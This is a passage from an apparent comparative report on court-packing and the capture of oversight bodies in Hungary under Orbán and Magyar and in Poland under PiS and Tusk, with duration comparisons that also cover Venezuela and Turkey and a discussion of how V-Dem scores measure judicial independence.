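| Prosecutor general | Péter Polt took office in December 2010 for nine years | 6 |
| Budget Council | Parliament abolished its expert staff and replaced the members from January 2011 | 7 |
| Data protection commissioner | Parliament closed the office at the end of 2011 and set up a new authority | 19 |
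| Central bank | Orbán's economy minister, György Matolcsy, became governor in March 2013 | 33 |
| Ombudsman | Székely replaced Szabó in September 2013 | 39 |

The audit office had been without a president for months, and the previous prosecutor general left, so the government needed to win only one vote to fill each post. Polt had already been prosecutor general from 2000 to 2006, and Daily News Hungary's *Former Fidesz MP candidate and chief prosecutor Péter Polt elected head* identifies him as a former parliamentary candidate for Fidesz.

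The Budget Council had embarrassed the government by criticizing its forecasts. The three-member council that replaced it included Domokos, and the new constitution gave this council a veto over the budget. The president of the republic may dissolve parliament if it has not passed a budget by 31 March. Officials whom a later government had not chosen could therefore bring it down.

The date when the government gained control of the central bank depends on the measure. The governor, András Simor, stayed until his term ended in March 2013. But parliament had changed the rules so that it chose the four outside members of the bank's seven-member rate-setting council, and it filled those seats in March 2011. In August 2012 the four outvoted Simor and his two deputies to cut interest rates. That puts effective control at about 27 months, six months before Simor left.

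### The government's case

Orbán called the 2010 election a "revolution at the voting booths" and argued that it gave him a mandate for sweeping change (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). The old constitution formally dated from 1949, under the Communists, but reformers had rewritten nearly all of it in 1989, and its preamble described it as temporary. Unlike its neighbors, Hungary had never adopted a new constitution, and parties besides Orbán's had also wanted one.

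The government also had arguments for specific measures. It presented the severance tax as a response to officials who had collected huge payments during an economic crisis. It said the lower retirement age would bring judges into line with other public employees and open careers to younger ones. It could also cite the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which accepted that a country need not let everyone challenge every law. The Constitutional Court annulled the Transitional Provisions because permanent rules belonged in the constitution's text, so the government could say that the Fourth Amendment merely complied with the ruling.

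Some of these reasons justify some kind of change, but they explain the timing badly. A parliament worried about tax fairness had no need to remove nearly all budget laws from review three weeks after losing a case, and a government that wanted equal retirement ages would not have exempted the Constitutional Court in 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) notes that the exemption let five judges whom the government preferred stay on.

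### What yearly scores can and cannot catch

The baseline year for the score-date tests is 2009. The dated events suggest when V-Dem's score for high court independence should cross the thresholds. The court annulled a retirement law, a homelessness law and a voter registration rule within six months, so it did not "usually" adopt the government's position in 2012. A capture date of 2011 or 2012 would therefore suggest that experts had rated the government's conduct rather than the court's, or had judged with hindsight.

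The majority changed on 3 April 2013, 92 days into the year. If experts rated the court 3 before that day and 1 from then on, the day-weighted score for 2013 would be (92 × 3 + 273 × 1) / 365, or 1.5. The court would then first meet the capture test in 2014, although a score based on the year-end situation would put that in 2013.

A second problem, particular to Hungary, is that V-Dem's question barely captures laws that stop cases from reaching the court. When parliament removed budget and tax laws from review in November 2010, the court lost much of its power but did not become more obedient in the cases that remained, so a careful expert could have left the score almost unchanged.

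### Two thirds for somebody else

Fidesz prepared for a possible defeat. In June 2025, ten months before the next election, parliament made Polt president of the Constitutional Court by 134 votes to 13. By the same margin it elected Ákos Kozma, then ombudsman, to the court for twelve years, and it made one of Polt's subordinates prosecutor general for nine, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025). Tamás Sulyok, a former president of the court, had become president of the republic in 2024 and could send laws back to parliament or refer them to the court.

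On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, defeated Orbán. Sadurski reports that Tisza won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, much as Fidesz had won 68 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote in 2022. Fidesz had designed the electoral system that produced both majorities. Tisza's two-thirds majority mattered because the Fundamental Law requires one to legislate in about 35 policy areas, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. With only a simple majority, Magyar would have been left with Orbán's officials and most of his rules.

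This report counts the Magyar government's time from 9 May, when the new parliament first sat. Sulyok refused to resign. On 29 May he asked the Venice Commission whether parliament could remove a president without finding that he had broken the law (Sulyok 2026, *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law*). He also asked the Constitutional Court whether constitutional amendments could end officials' terms.

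All 15 Constitutional Court judges had joined the court under Orbán. On 19 June seven of them asked to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, and Polt took the case off the agenda, according to Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). The court would have had trouble helping Sulyok in any case, because Orbán's Fourth Amendment had barred it from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. Fidesz wrote that rule to protect its own majority, and it now prevented the court from reviewing the content of amendments passed by Magyar's majority.

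The government published its draft on 22 June, and on 13 July parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting. Sulyok signed it five days later. The amendment ended his term the day after it took effect. It also restored the age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed Polt and three others on 1 September. A fifth judge, the former Fidesz defense minister Csaba Hende, had already left because of the new rules. The amendment cut judges' terms from twelve years to nine. The court regained its power to review budget and tax laws, and its judges could again elect its president.

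The table compares the two governments' progress.

| Step | Orbán, from 29 May 2010 | Magyar, from 9 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First amendment to the court's rules | 37 days | 65 days |
| A new head of state in office | 69 days, when the old president's term ended | 102 days, after removing the old president |
| First new constitutional judge elected | under 2 months | 79 days |
| Near-majority on the court | 7 of 15 judges after 15 months | 6 of 15 judges after under 7 months |
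| Majority on the court | 34 months | not reached by December 2026 |

Parliament elected Baka head of state on 11 August (Hallam, 2026, *Hungary's parliament elects Orban critic as new president*), fourteen and a half years after Orbán's majority ended Baka's term at the Supreme Court.

Magyar got six judges onto the court faster than Orbán got seven because he vacated existing seats, while Orbán mostly added new ones. Parliament elected the first new judge, the law professor Pál Sonnevend, on 27 July. On 15 September it elected five more by 137 votes to six, four to fill vacancies and one to replace a judge whose term ended in November. Fidesz and its ally walked out, calling the procedure illegitimate, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait*. The far-right Mi Hazánk party stayed and proposed five candidates of its own, but a parliamentary committee supported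 none of them.

By 2 November Sonnevend was the court's president. Teraz.sk's *Maďarský parlament zvolil za predsedu Ústavného súdu Pála Sonnevenda* (2026) reports that parliament chose him, although the amendment had just given the judges the power to choose the president.

In December 2026, nine of the 15 judges are still those elected by parliament under Orbán, and this majority can now review budgets and taxes as well. The next regular vacancies will probably come in late 2028, when the terms of judges elected in 2016 end. If nobody resigns and the planned new constitution does not change the court's membership, Magyar's side would gain a majority on the court after about 30 months, close to Orbán's 34.

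### Objections to the July amendment, and the replies

Critics of Orbán led the objections. Human Rights Watch accepted in June that the new government had a mandate to undo the "arbitrary stacking" of institutions, but said the plan lacked due process. It compared the new age limit with Orbán's retirement law of 2011, since both used a general age rule to remove particular people. Magyar had said openly that he wanted Polt, who was 70, to go. The Croatian broadcaster HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reported similar criticism of the fast-tracked election of Sonnevend.

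Judges had an age limit of 70 until Fidesz abolished it, and OSW describes the changes as a return to the rules in force before 2012. That is a fair defense of the age chosen but only a partial defense of applying it to sitting judges, because the government could have applied it only to future ones.

Fazekas and her colleagues at the Helsinki Committee also criticize the age limit, but for removing too few people. They would have ended the term of every judge nominated by one party alone, because Fidesz had rewritten the rules for electing judges to shut out the opposition. That criterion would have been consistent, and they wanted to pair it with rules giving today's opposition a real say in choosing successors. Parliament adopted no such rules, so Tisza can fill every vacancy by itself, as Fidesz could.

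The most common complaint was about speed. The government gave the public five days to comment, although even ordinary bills require at least eight, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026). The government cited urgency and promised a slower, broader process for a new constitution. It did have a deadline, because some of the EU money frozen under Orbán was about to expire, as Jaraczewski explains in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026), but an eight-day consultation would have taken only three more days.

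Amnesty International Hungary thought Sulyok unfit for office but wanted parliament to impeach him rather than remove him by constitutional amendment, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*. Impeachment requires a proven, intentional breach of the law, and the Constitutional Court decides the case. It might well have failed there, because Polt led the court and seven judges had just declared a conflict of interest over Sulyok's petition.

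Two days after the vote, the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski published the fullest defense of the removal on Verfassungsblog. The same parliament elected her to the Constitutional Court two months later. She argued that the clause was temporary and openly targeted Sulyok, and that he had forfeited his claim to stand above politics. In 2025 he had signed, without comment, an amendment that let ministers suspend some people's citizenship and prepared the ground for a ban on the Budapest Pride march. She conceded that the closest precedents were Orbán's removals of Baka and the data protection commissioner, both of which European courts had condemned, but argued that such a step can be legitimate when it rebuilds the rule of law.

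bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's president signs constitutional amendment ending his own mandate* summarizes the warning Sulyok gave when he signed, that any future two-thirds majority can now end the mandate of a president it dislikes in the same way. His silence in 2025 is good evidence about his motives, but it does not refute the warning. The amendment's least defensible part may be a new twelve-year limit on serving in parliament, which mainly affects the opposition's experienced deputies. Fazekas and colleagues call it the most problematic provision, and it has no obvious connection to repairing the courts.

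Under Kosař and Šipulová's definition, Magyar packed the court, because an irregular change in its membership restricted the old majority. Whether he has also captured it depends on rulings the new bench has yet to make. Chronowski said at her hearing in September that if the court annulled one of the new government's laws, she would count it as proof that the transition had worked. According to *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg 2026), the Venice Commission first promised an urgent opinion but is now due to take up the questions from Sulyok and the government on 11 and 12 December.

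## Poland from 2015: thirteen months for the tribunal, and a Supreme Court that held longer

Amending Poland's constitution takes two thirds of the votes in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, or 307 votes when all 460 deputies attend. Law and Justice (PiS) won 235 seats in the election of October 2015. The government it formed on 16 November, with Beata Szydło as prime minister, therefore could not amend the constitution to enlarge the Constitutional Tribunal, take budgets out of its review or write annulled laws into the constitution, as Orbán had done. But it controlled the tribunal by 20 December 2016, just over 13 months after taking office. The government took four times as long to install a president of its choosing at the Supreme Court, which hears final appeals in ordinary cases, and many of that court's judges went on resisting after that.

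PiS had two advantages that did not depend on a constitutional majority. The Sejm elects the tribunal's 15 judges by absolute majority, for single nine-year terms. President Andrzej Duda, who took office in August 2015, also came from PiS, so the government had little reason to fear a veto. New judges take their oath before the president, and this turned out to matter even more than the veto.

### Who packed the tribunal first

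Five tribunal judges' terms were due to end in late 2015, three on 6 November and two in early December. In May, Robert Kropiwnicki, a deputy from the governing Civic Platform party, proposed a clause that let the outgoing Sejm fill all five seats. He said the next parliament would not elect judges before February or March, which would leave the tribunal short of judges. In June, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights warned senators that the clause was unacceptable because two of the seats belonged to the next Sejm, according to its report *The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015-2016* (Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed, 2016). The old Sejm elected its five judges on 8 October, 17 days before the election. The new Sejm first met on 12 November and elected judges 20 days later, earlier than Kropiwnicki had predicted.

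PiS could therefore say that its opponents had tried to pack the tribunal first. PiS deputies challenged the clause before the tribunal on 23 October, but withdrew the case on 10 November, after winning the election. Duda refused to swear in any of the five. On 25 November the Sejm declared their election void, which no Sejm had ever done to its predecessor's choices. On 30 November the tribunal asked the Sejm not to elect anyone until the judges had ruled. On 2 December the Sejm elected five other people, and Duda swore in four of them that night, hours before the tribunal announced its judgment. His office did not invite the media. The fifth, Julia Przyłębska, took her oath a week later.

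Civic Platform deputies had meanwhile refiled PiS's abandoned application, so they were asking the tribunal to review their own party's law. The European Court of Human Rights sets out the reasoning of the 3 December judgment in *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021). The tribunal held that the Sejm in office on the day a seat falls vacant must fill it, so the October election was valid for the three seats that fell vacant on 6 November and invalid for the two that fell vacant in December. It added that if a parliament could elect judges for future vacancies, it could also fill seats that would open years later. The president had to receive a judge's oath without delay and had no say in who sat on the court.

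PiS was right about two of the five seats, and the ruling gave it those two, but its complaint did not justify taking the other three. The party answered that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over the Sejm's choice of judges. It also argued that the tribunal could not be neutral, because its judges had helped to draft the June law. Stanisław Piotrowicz, a PiS deputy, said this made them judges in their own case. The objection had some merit, although the tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, and its vice-president, Stanisław Biernat, who had both attended the parliamentary subcommittee, did not sit on the panel that decided the case.

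Another argument for replacing the judges was that the tribunal could have paralysed any attempt to reform the state. An article in Kurier Plus makes this argument, citing the tribunal's judgment on the "lustration" law, an earlier PiS measure for exposing people who had collaborated with the communist secret police. Piotrowicz told the Sejm much the same. This is a weak reason for replacing judges, because a court that could never obstruct a government's program would not be a check on it.

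### A law the judges could obey only by giving in

Rzepliński refused to assign cases to the three judges whose seats were already taken. On 12 January 2016 he admitted the other two, which brought the number of working judges to twelve. By then the government had passed a law, in force from 28 December, that changed how the tribunal worked. It had three main rules:

- At least 13 of the 15 judges had to hear most important cases.
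- Annulling a law took two thirds of the votes, where a simple majority had been enough.
- The judges had to take cases in the order in which they arrived.

With only twelve judges, Rzepliński could not form a bench of 13 unless he seated the three disputed ones. If he had, PiS would have had five judges on a bench of 15, and annulling a law would have required the votes of all ten other judges. On a bench of 13 that included the five, the other eight could not have annulled a law on their own, since that took nine votes. The rule on the order of cases would have put each new PiS law behind a long queue of older cases.

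The judges could not have sat to review this law if they had followed its rules. They decided that those rules could not apply to a case about the rules themselves. On 9 March 2016, sitting as twelve, they annulled the whole law as a mechanism for paralysing the tribunal. Polish judgments take legal effect when they are published in the Journal of Laws, which the government prints. Szydło refused to publish this one, on the ground that a bench of twelve could not issue a judgment. The government finally published it in June 2018, with a note that the judges had broken the law and that the act they had annulled was no longer in force.

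The Venice Commission agreed with the judges about the effect of the changes. Agence Europe's *Reforms of Constitutional Court impinge upon rule of law, says Venice Commission* (2016) reported that the commission said the measures undermined democracy and the rule of law. But the commission also held the previous parliamentary majority partly responsible for the crisis.

In July 2016 the Sejm passed a replacement law. The Council of Europe's *New Polish law on constitutional tribunal gives excessive power to parliament* (2016) reports that the Venice Commission found some improvements in it but concluded that it still failed to meet two essential standards, the independence of the judiciary and the tribunal's position as final arbiter. One clause ordered the tribunal's president to assign cases to every judge who had taken the oath before Duda, including the three disputed judges. The tribunal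 annulled that clause on 11 August, and Szydło did not publish that judgment either.

Rzepliński's term as a judge ended on 19 December 2016. Laws that the Sejm had passed in the preceding three weeks created the post of acting president, and Duda appointed Przyłębska to it on 20 December. She admitted the three disputed judges the same day. Only six judges then voted on candidates for the permanent post, and Duda appointed her to it.

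The government had tried to take control of the tribunal sooner. Its first law, of November 2015, would have ended Rzepliński's presidency within three months, by early March 2016, but the tribunal annulled that provision on 9 December 2015. Had he left in March, PiS could have put its own president in charge less than four months after taking office. The judges' resistance delayed this by about nine and a half months, until his term ended.

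### Control before a majority

By December 2016, PiS had elected only seven of the 15 judges, including the disputed three. In February 2017, 15 months after the start date, it replaced a judge who had left early, which gave it an eighth judge and a majority. Without the disputed three, whom it elected by breaking the rules, the party would not have had a majority until December 2019, nearly three years later and about four years after the start date.

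The government had effective control of the tribunal before it had an eighth judge, because the tribunal's president assigns cases to panels. As president, Przyłębska sent Biernat on leave for the rest of his term. The justice minister challenged the 2010 election of three other judges, which kept them out of many cases. In October 2017 a panel of five considered whether the disputed judges could lawfully sit. Two of them were on the panel, one as its chair, so Piotrowicz's 2015 objection to judges deciding their own case applied far more strongly here than it had then. The panel ruled in their favor by four votes to one.

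The tribunal soon began to help the government. In June 2017 it faulted the rules for choosing the judicial council, a ruling the government cited when it replaced the council's members. In October 2020 it outlawed nearly all abortions that were still legal in Poland, after PiS deputies brought a case on a question that the party had not settled in parliament. A year later, at the prime minister's request, it ruled that parts of EU law conflicted with the constitution.

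The best date for effective control is therefore 20 December 2016, 13 months after the start date. Waiting until the government had a majority on the tribunal would make it 15 months. March 2016, when the government stopped publishing judgments, is a weaker choice because the tribunal kept ruling against the government for the rest of that year, and courts and city councils said they would follow its unpublished rulings.

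The government's control of the tribunal had limits. In 2023 several judges claimed that Przyłębska's term as president had expired and refused to sit with her. For months the tribunal could not assemble a full bench to rule on a law that the government needed to unlock EU money.

The dispute over the three seats reached the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg through Xero Flor, a turf company that wanted more compensation for damage by wild boar and deer and had complained to the Polish tribunal. A panel that included Mariusz Muszyński, one of the disputed judges, dismissed the case by three votes to two on 5 July 2017, the day Duda made him the tribunal's vice-president. The European Court found in 2021 that such a panel was not a tribunal established by law. Within months the Polish tribunal ruled, at the justice minister's request, that the Strasbourg court had no power to review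 the election of the tribunal's judges.

### The Supreme Court buys time

With the tribunal under control, the government could change the other courts without worrying that anyone would annul its laws. In December 2017, the European Commission warned that constitutionality could no longer be "verified and guaranteed by an independent constitutional tribunal," as the think tank ESI quotes in *Poland and the end of the Rule of Law*. The Rafto Foundation's *Timeline constitutional reforms in Poland* reports the Commission's count of more than 13 laws on the justice system that Polish authorities adopted in two years. The Batory Foundation, a Polish charity, objected that parliament made many of these changes by ordinary laws and without public consultation.

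The government's first attempt to replace the Supreme Court's judges failed. In July 2017 parliament passed a law that would have retired all of them except those the justice minister chose to keep. After large demonstrations, President Duda vetoed it, along with a law on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. He signed revised versions of both that December.

The new council came first. Judges had previously elected its 15 judge members, but in March 2018, 27 months after the start date, the Sejm ended their terms early and chose 15 others. The government replied to critics that some EU countries have no such council and that in Spain parliament elects the judges who sit on it. The *White Paper on the Reform of the Polish Judiciary* (2018) devoted a chapter to such comparisons. But Spain requires a three-fifths majority, while the Polish law let the ruling party fall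 back on an absolute majority.

The second law lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65, starting in July 2018. It affected 27 of the court's 72 judges, who could stay only with Duda's consent. One of them was the court's First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, although the constitution gave her a six-year term that ran until April 2020. She refused to recognize her retirement and kept coming to work.

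On 19 October 2018, about three and a half months after the forced retirements and with the case still pending, the Court of Justice of the EU ordered Poland to suspend the law and let the judges return. The order came early enough for them to go back to their old jobs. Parliament reversed the retirements in a new law, and Gersdorf served out her term. Hungary's judges had waited ten months for a ruling on a similar law, and only a minority returned.

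While the older judges stayed, the government worked around them. It created two new chambers, one to discipline judges and lawyers and one to rule on the validity of elections, and staffed both with nominees of the new council. In January 2020 the three older chambers resolved that the council's nominees could not lawfully sit as judges. In April the Constitutional Tribunal, which PiS had already captured, annulled that resolution, helping PiS to overcome the Supreme Court's resistance.

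When Gersdorf's term ended, the Supreme Court's judges voted on candidates to succeed her. Włodzimierz Wróbel, from the older group, received 50 votes and Małgorzata Manowska, a former deputy justice minister under PiS, received 25. Duda could appoint any of the five nominees and chose Manowska, who took office on 26 May 2020, 54 months after the start date.

The government gained control of the court's leadership on that date, but it never gained effective control of the whole court. Older judges kept ruling against it and sending questions to the EU court in Luxembourg. In October 2021 the EU court fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping the disciplinary chamber running, and parliament abolished the chamber in 2022.

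The tribunal and the Supreme Court differed in size and in the EU support they received, as well as in their judges' courage. The tribunal has 15 members, and its president decides which of them hear each case. The Supreme Court had several times as many judges, most of them years from retirement. In January 2016 the Commission responded to the attack on the tribunal by opening a formal dialogue with Warsaw, which produced recommendations that the government could ignore. By 2018 the Commission was suing Poland over the Supreme Court in the EU's Court of Justice, which could issue orders backed by fines.

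### The other oversight bodies

| Body | What happened | Months after the start date |
|---|---|---|
| Public broadcasters | A law of January 2016 let a minister replace their managers, and Jacek Kurski, a former PiS politician, took over public television | 1 |
| Prosecution service | In March 2016 the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, also became prosecutor general | 3 |
| Central bank | Adam Glapiński, a long-standing ally of Kaczyński, became governor in June 2016 | 7 |
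| Audit office | In August 2019 the Sejm elected Marian Banaś, the PiS government's finance minister, as its president | 45 |
| Ombudsman | Adam Bodnar left office in July 2021 | 68 |

The government needed only ordinary laws to take control of the broadcasters and the prosecution service. Poland had separated the prosecution service from the justice ministry only in 2010, so the government could present merging them again as a return to the earlier arrangement. The merger put one politician in charge of every criminal investigation, including those into his colleagues. Glapiński became central bank governor after his predecessor's term ended, and his appointment broke no rule.

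The audit office shows why an appointment is poor evidence of control. Soon after Banaś took over, journalists published allegations about his property and finances, and PiS leaders asked him to resign. He refused, and the constitution protected his six-year term. His auditors then examined one government project after another. In 2021 they reported that the prime minister had no legal basis for ordering preparations for a postal presidential election planned for May 2020, which never took place.

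Bodnar, the ombudsman elected by the previous parliament, brought several of the main cases against the government, including the challenge to the disputed judges. His term ended in September 2020, but the law kept him in office until parliament agreed on a successor, and by then the opposition had a majority in the Senate, which had to approve the appointment. In April 2021 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that he could not stay on, but the government still could not install its own candidate. Marcin Wiącek, who succeeded him that year, was a compromise whom the opposition also supported, so the government did not gain control of the office.

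### Did breaking the rules do more damage?

Hungary's government changed its courts mostly through constitutional amendments and new laws, while Poland's often acted against the constitution. Aydin-Cakir (2023), in *The varying effect of court-curbing*, calls the Hungarian approach formal and the Polish one informal, and compares how much each hurt the courts. Informal methods include removing judges unilaterally, or threatening to, without a solid legal basis. Using the synthetic control method, the study found that judicial independence fell much further under the informal approach. The government's attacks reduced public confidence in the judiciary by almost 15 percent in Poland, while Hungary saw no significant decline.

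Aydin-Cakir's explanation is based on public trust. An openly illegal attack causes an outcry and makes the courts look illegitimate, and judges without public trust are weaker. A formal reform looks lawful, so people go on trusting the courts. Judges who know this may feel strong enough to keep ruling against the government, at least for a while.

This account fits the Hungarian court, whose judges annulled several of Orbán's laws in 2011 and 2012. It fits Poland less well, because judges there became more outspoken as the attacks grew, and many of them marched through Warsaw in their robes in January 2020. Confidence in the courts may also have fallen more directly because of a billboard campaign against judges that a state-backed foundation paid for in 2017.

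With only one country in each group, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from differences between the countries. Poland's courts were more independent than Hungary's when the pressure started, so they had more independence to lose. The categories also overlap. Both countries lowered judges' retirement age by an ordinary law, and a PiS government with 307 seats might have done formally what it did informally in 2015. Expert scores may also understate formal damage such as Hungary's 2010 limit on its court's jurisdiction. The study is good evidence that Poland's courts lost a lot of independence, but weaker evidence that a government does less harm when it follows the rules.

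### What the scores should show

The baseline for V-Dem's scores is 2014. If the scores follow the rulings, high court independence should stay high through most of 2016, when the tribunal repeatedly annulled laws the government cared about. Government compliance with the court should collapse that same year, because Szydło was refusing to publish the judgments. An early drop in both would suggest that experts had lowered the tribunal's independence score because of what the government did to it.

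Przyłębska took over with twelve days of 2016 left. If experts rated the tribunal 3 before then and 1 afterwards, its day-weighted score for 2016 would be (354 × 3 + 12 × 1) / 366, or 2.9. The fall test and the capture test would then both give a score date of 2017, which implies a duration of between thirteen and a half and twenty-five and a half months. The actual duration, 13 months and four days, is just below that range. A year-end score would put both dates in 2016, with a range of one and a half to thirteen and a half months. The choice of method therefore moves the score date by a year, about as long as the capture itself took in Poland, the fastest of the four countries.

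V-Dem's 2021 report ranked Poland as the country whose liberal democracy score had fallen most between 2010 and 2020, ahead of Hungary and Turkey. The score also covers elections, the media and civil liberties, so it cannot show when any one court was neutralized.

### Restoration without the president's signature

PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took office on 13 December. The tribunal remained captured, the president was aligned with PiS, and the coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override his veto.

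The new government moved fastest where it could avoid the president. Within a week the culture minister had replaced the management of public television, using company law to bypass the media council that PiS had created. PiS called this an illegal takeover. Changing the tribunal was harder. In March 2024 the Sejm declared three of the 2015 appointments flawed, and the government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings. *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (Review of Democracy, 2026) recounts that Bodnar, by then justice minister, drafted laws that would have replaced the tribunal's judges and kept active politicians off it for a time. Duda sent the laws to the tribunal instead of signing them, so the judges got to review the laws that would have replaced them. In 2025 the PiS-backed candidate Karol Nawrocki won the presidential election, which ended the prospect of reforming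 the tribunal through legislation.

According to Szczerbiak's *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (2026), the government justified ignoring the rulings by arguing that the disputed judges and their successors had "contaminated" the whole tribunal. It could cite the Strasbourg judgment and a similar one from the EU court in December 2025. Its opponents replied that no government may choose which judgments to recognize. *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, published by the Center for Fundamental Rights, a conservative think tank in Budapest, goes further and describes the dispute as one between a nation's elected authorities and judges serving Brussels. The government had a better legal argument than Szydło did in 2016, because two European courts supported it. But like her, it ignored the tribunal's rulings, which left Poland with no constitutional court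 that both sides would obey.

The new Sejm left the tribunal's vacancies unfilled for more than two years. It began electing judges in March 2026, and by September, 33 months after Tusk took office, it had elected eight, a majority of the tribunal. Nawrocki received the oaths of three. Do Rzeczy's *Karol Nawrocki przyjął ślubowanie od kolejnego sędziego TK* (2026) reported the third, taken by Sławomir Patyra on 28 July. Nawrocki refused the oaths of the other five, including Maciej Berek, until recently a minister under Tusk, whom the Sejm elected on 4 September. Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026) reported that Nawrocki had asked for documents on Berek's legal practice. The five then took their oaths in parliament.

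Tusk can cite the tribunal's December 2015 ruling that the president must receive new judges' oaths at once and has no say in choosing the judges. Nawrocki can cite its October 2017 ruling, by a panel with two disputed judges, that nobody can take up the post without the oath. The constitutional reasoning in the 2015 ruling is much fuller. Jaraczewski (2026), in *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, calls the oath largely ceremonial.

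On 30 October 2026 the new judges entered the tribunal's building under state protection. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, claimed to be acting head as the judge with the longest experience. She suspended the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to PiS, and his deputy for a month. Xinhua's *How Poland's Constitutional Tribunal row affects its politics?* (2026) describes clashes between protesters and police and a late-night confrontation between Nawrocki and several of the judges at the entrance. Święczkowski and Nawrocki called it a coup.

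Four days later she convened a general assembly, which needs two thirds of the judges. Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026) explains that this would normally mean ten of 15, but only the eight new judges came. Her side left out the two suspended judges and the last of the disputed appointees, which reduced the total to 12 and the number required to eight. In 2016 the old tribunal also reached a valid bench by counting only the judges it considered able to sit, but a judgment had already settled who those were, whereas the judges of 2026 decided this themselves.

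In December 2026 the tribunal has eight judges elected by the current majority and seven from the PiS years, and two people claim to run it. On 4 December, after the month's suspension should have ended, the eight met again under Korwin-Piotrowska and voted to assign cases in alphabetical order of the judges' names. That would make it harder to pick panels for a particular result, as Przyłębska had done to control the tribunal before she had a majority. Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reported that Korwin-Piotrowska had counted 1,171 pending cases, while Święczkowski put the real backlog at 300 and said the tribunal had issued more than 85 judgments under him. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026), Korwin-Piotrowska also said that Święczkowski had not decided any citizen's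 complaint in 2026.

On 18 November three chambers of the Supreme Court resolved that the Constitutional Tribunal's judgments are valid even if the government does not publish them, as Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026) reported. Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) describes this as a defeat for Tusk. The government has a reason to ignore the resolution, because it does not regard the judges of one of the three chambers, which handles election cases, as lawfully appointed. Ten years earlier, Supreme Court judges had said that the rulings Szydło would not publish were also valid.

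A rise in the tribunal's V-Dem score after 2023 would be poor evidence of recovery. V-Dem's question is about the tribunal's independence from the government of the day, which from December 2023 was Tusk's. Święczkowski's tribunal often ruled against that government, so an expert who answered the question literally could give a high score to the same judges who scored low under PiS, while one who considered the judges' loyalties would leave the score unchanged. Version 16 of the data ends with 2025, before the Sejm elected any of the eight new judges.

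Abortion may be the new judges' first serious test. Nawrocki vetoed a return to the law that applied before the 2020 ruling, and Tusk has said that the tribunal should now rule on it. If the judges restore that law, critics will say that Tusk has used the tribunal as PiS did in 2020. A judgment that Tusk did not want, and that his government still published, would be better evidence of the tribunal's independence.

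## The four durations compared, and what explains them

Chávez's allies filled every seat on Venezuela's high court within eleven months, four months less than PiS took to win its majority in Poland. But Chávez waited 70 months for a court he could rely on, compared with 13 months for PiS. The table counts months from each start date.

| | Venezuela (February 1999) | Turkey (November 2002) | Hungary (May 2010) | Poland (November 2015) |
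|---|---|---|---|---|
| High court: majority date | 11 | about 110 | 34 | 15 |
| High court: effective control | 70 (range 61 to 73) | not reached after 288 | 34 (54 on a stricter test) | 13 (15 on a stricter test) |
| Courts as a whole | 70 | 164 to 167 | no clear date | not reached after 96, when PiS left office |
| Chief prosecutor | 22 | 143 | 6 | 3 |
| Central bank | 77 | 220 | 33 | 7 |
| State audit office | 22 | no firm date | 1 | not reached |
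| Approximate score date | by 2000 | 2011 for the fall, 2017 for near-collapse | a fall, but no clear date | not established |

The figures for oversight bodies mark the month when a loyal official took over or a law ended the body's independence, a standard that is easier to meet than effective control. Turkey's prosecutors depend on the judicial council for their careers, so their figure is the month when the government gained control of the council. Poland's audit office never came under control, because the man PiS chose to run it turned against the party.

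Turkey is the slowest in every row where it has a figure. In all four countries the government controlled the prosecutors before it controlled the high court. That order helped the leaders, because a friendly prosecutor could keep cases against ministers away from judges who were still independent.

### Where scores and events disagree

The score dates are approximate because scholars mostly report figures for these countries on the judicial constraints index or V-Dem's own scale, not the 0 to 4 scores that the fall and capture tests need.

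In Venezuela, the index halved between 1998 and 2000, at least four years before Chávez controlled the tribunal. In Turkey, high court independence dropped in 2011, five years before the government controlled the judiciary. The index fell later. Sobreira reports values of 0.39 in 2016 and 0.14 in 2017, so its collapse came within a year of the 2016 purge of judges.

For Hungary the index errs in the opposite direction, understating how far the courts were captured. It fell from 0.9 before Orbán's return to 0.62 in 2024, by which time parliament had elected every constitutional judge under his government. Venezuela scored 0.64 in 1998, before Chávez took office, so the index rates Hungary's captured courts about the same as the courts Chávez inherited. Sobreira suggests that Orbán may not have finished subduing the court, or that his earlier changes may already have kept it from interfering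 much. The dated events favor the second explanation, since parliament had removed budgets and taxes from the court's review and could cancel its rulings by amending the constitution. Hungary's ordinary judges also kept some independence, which raises the index.

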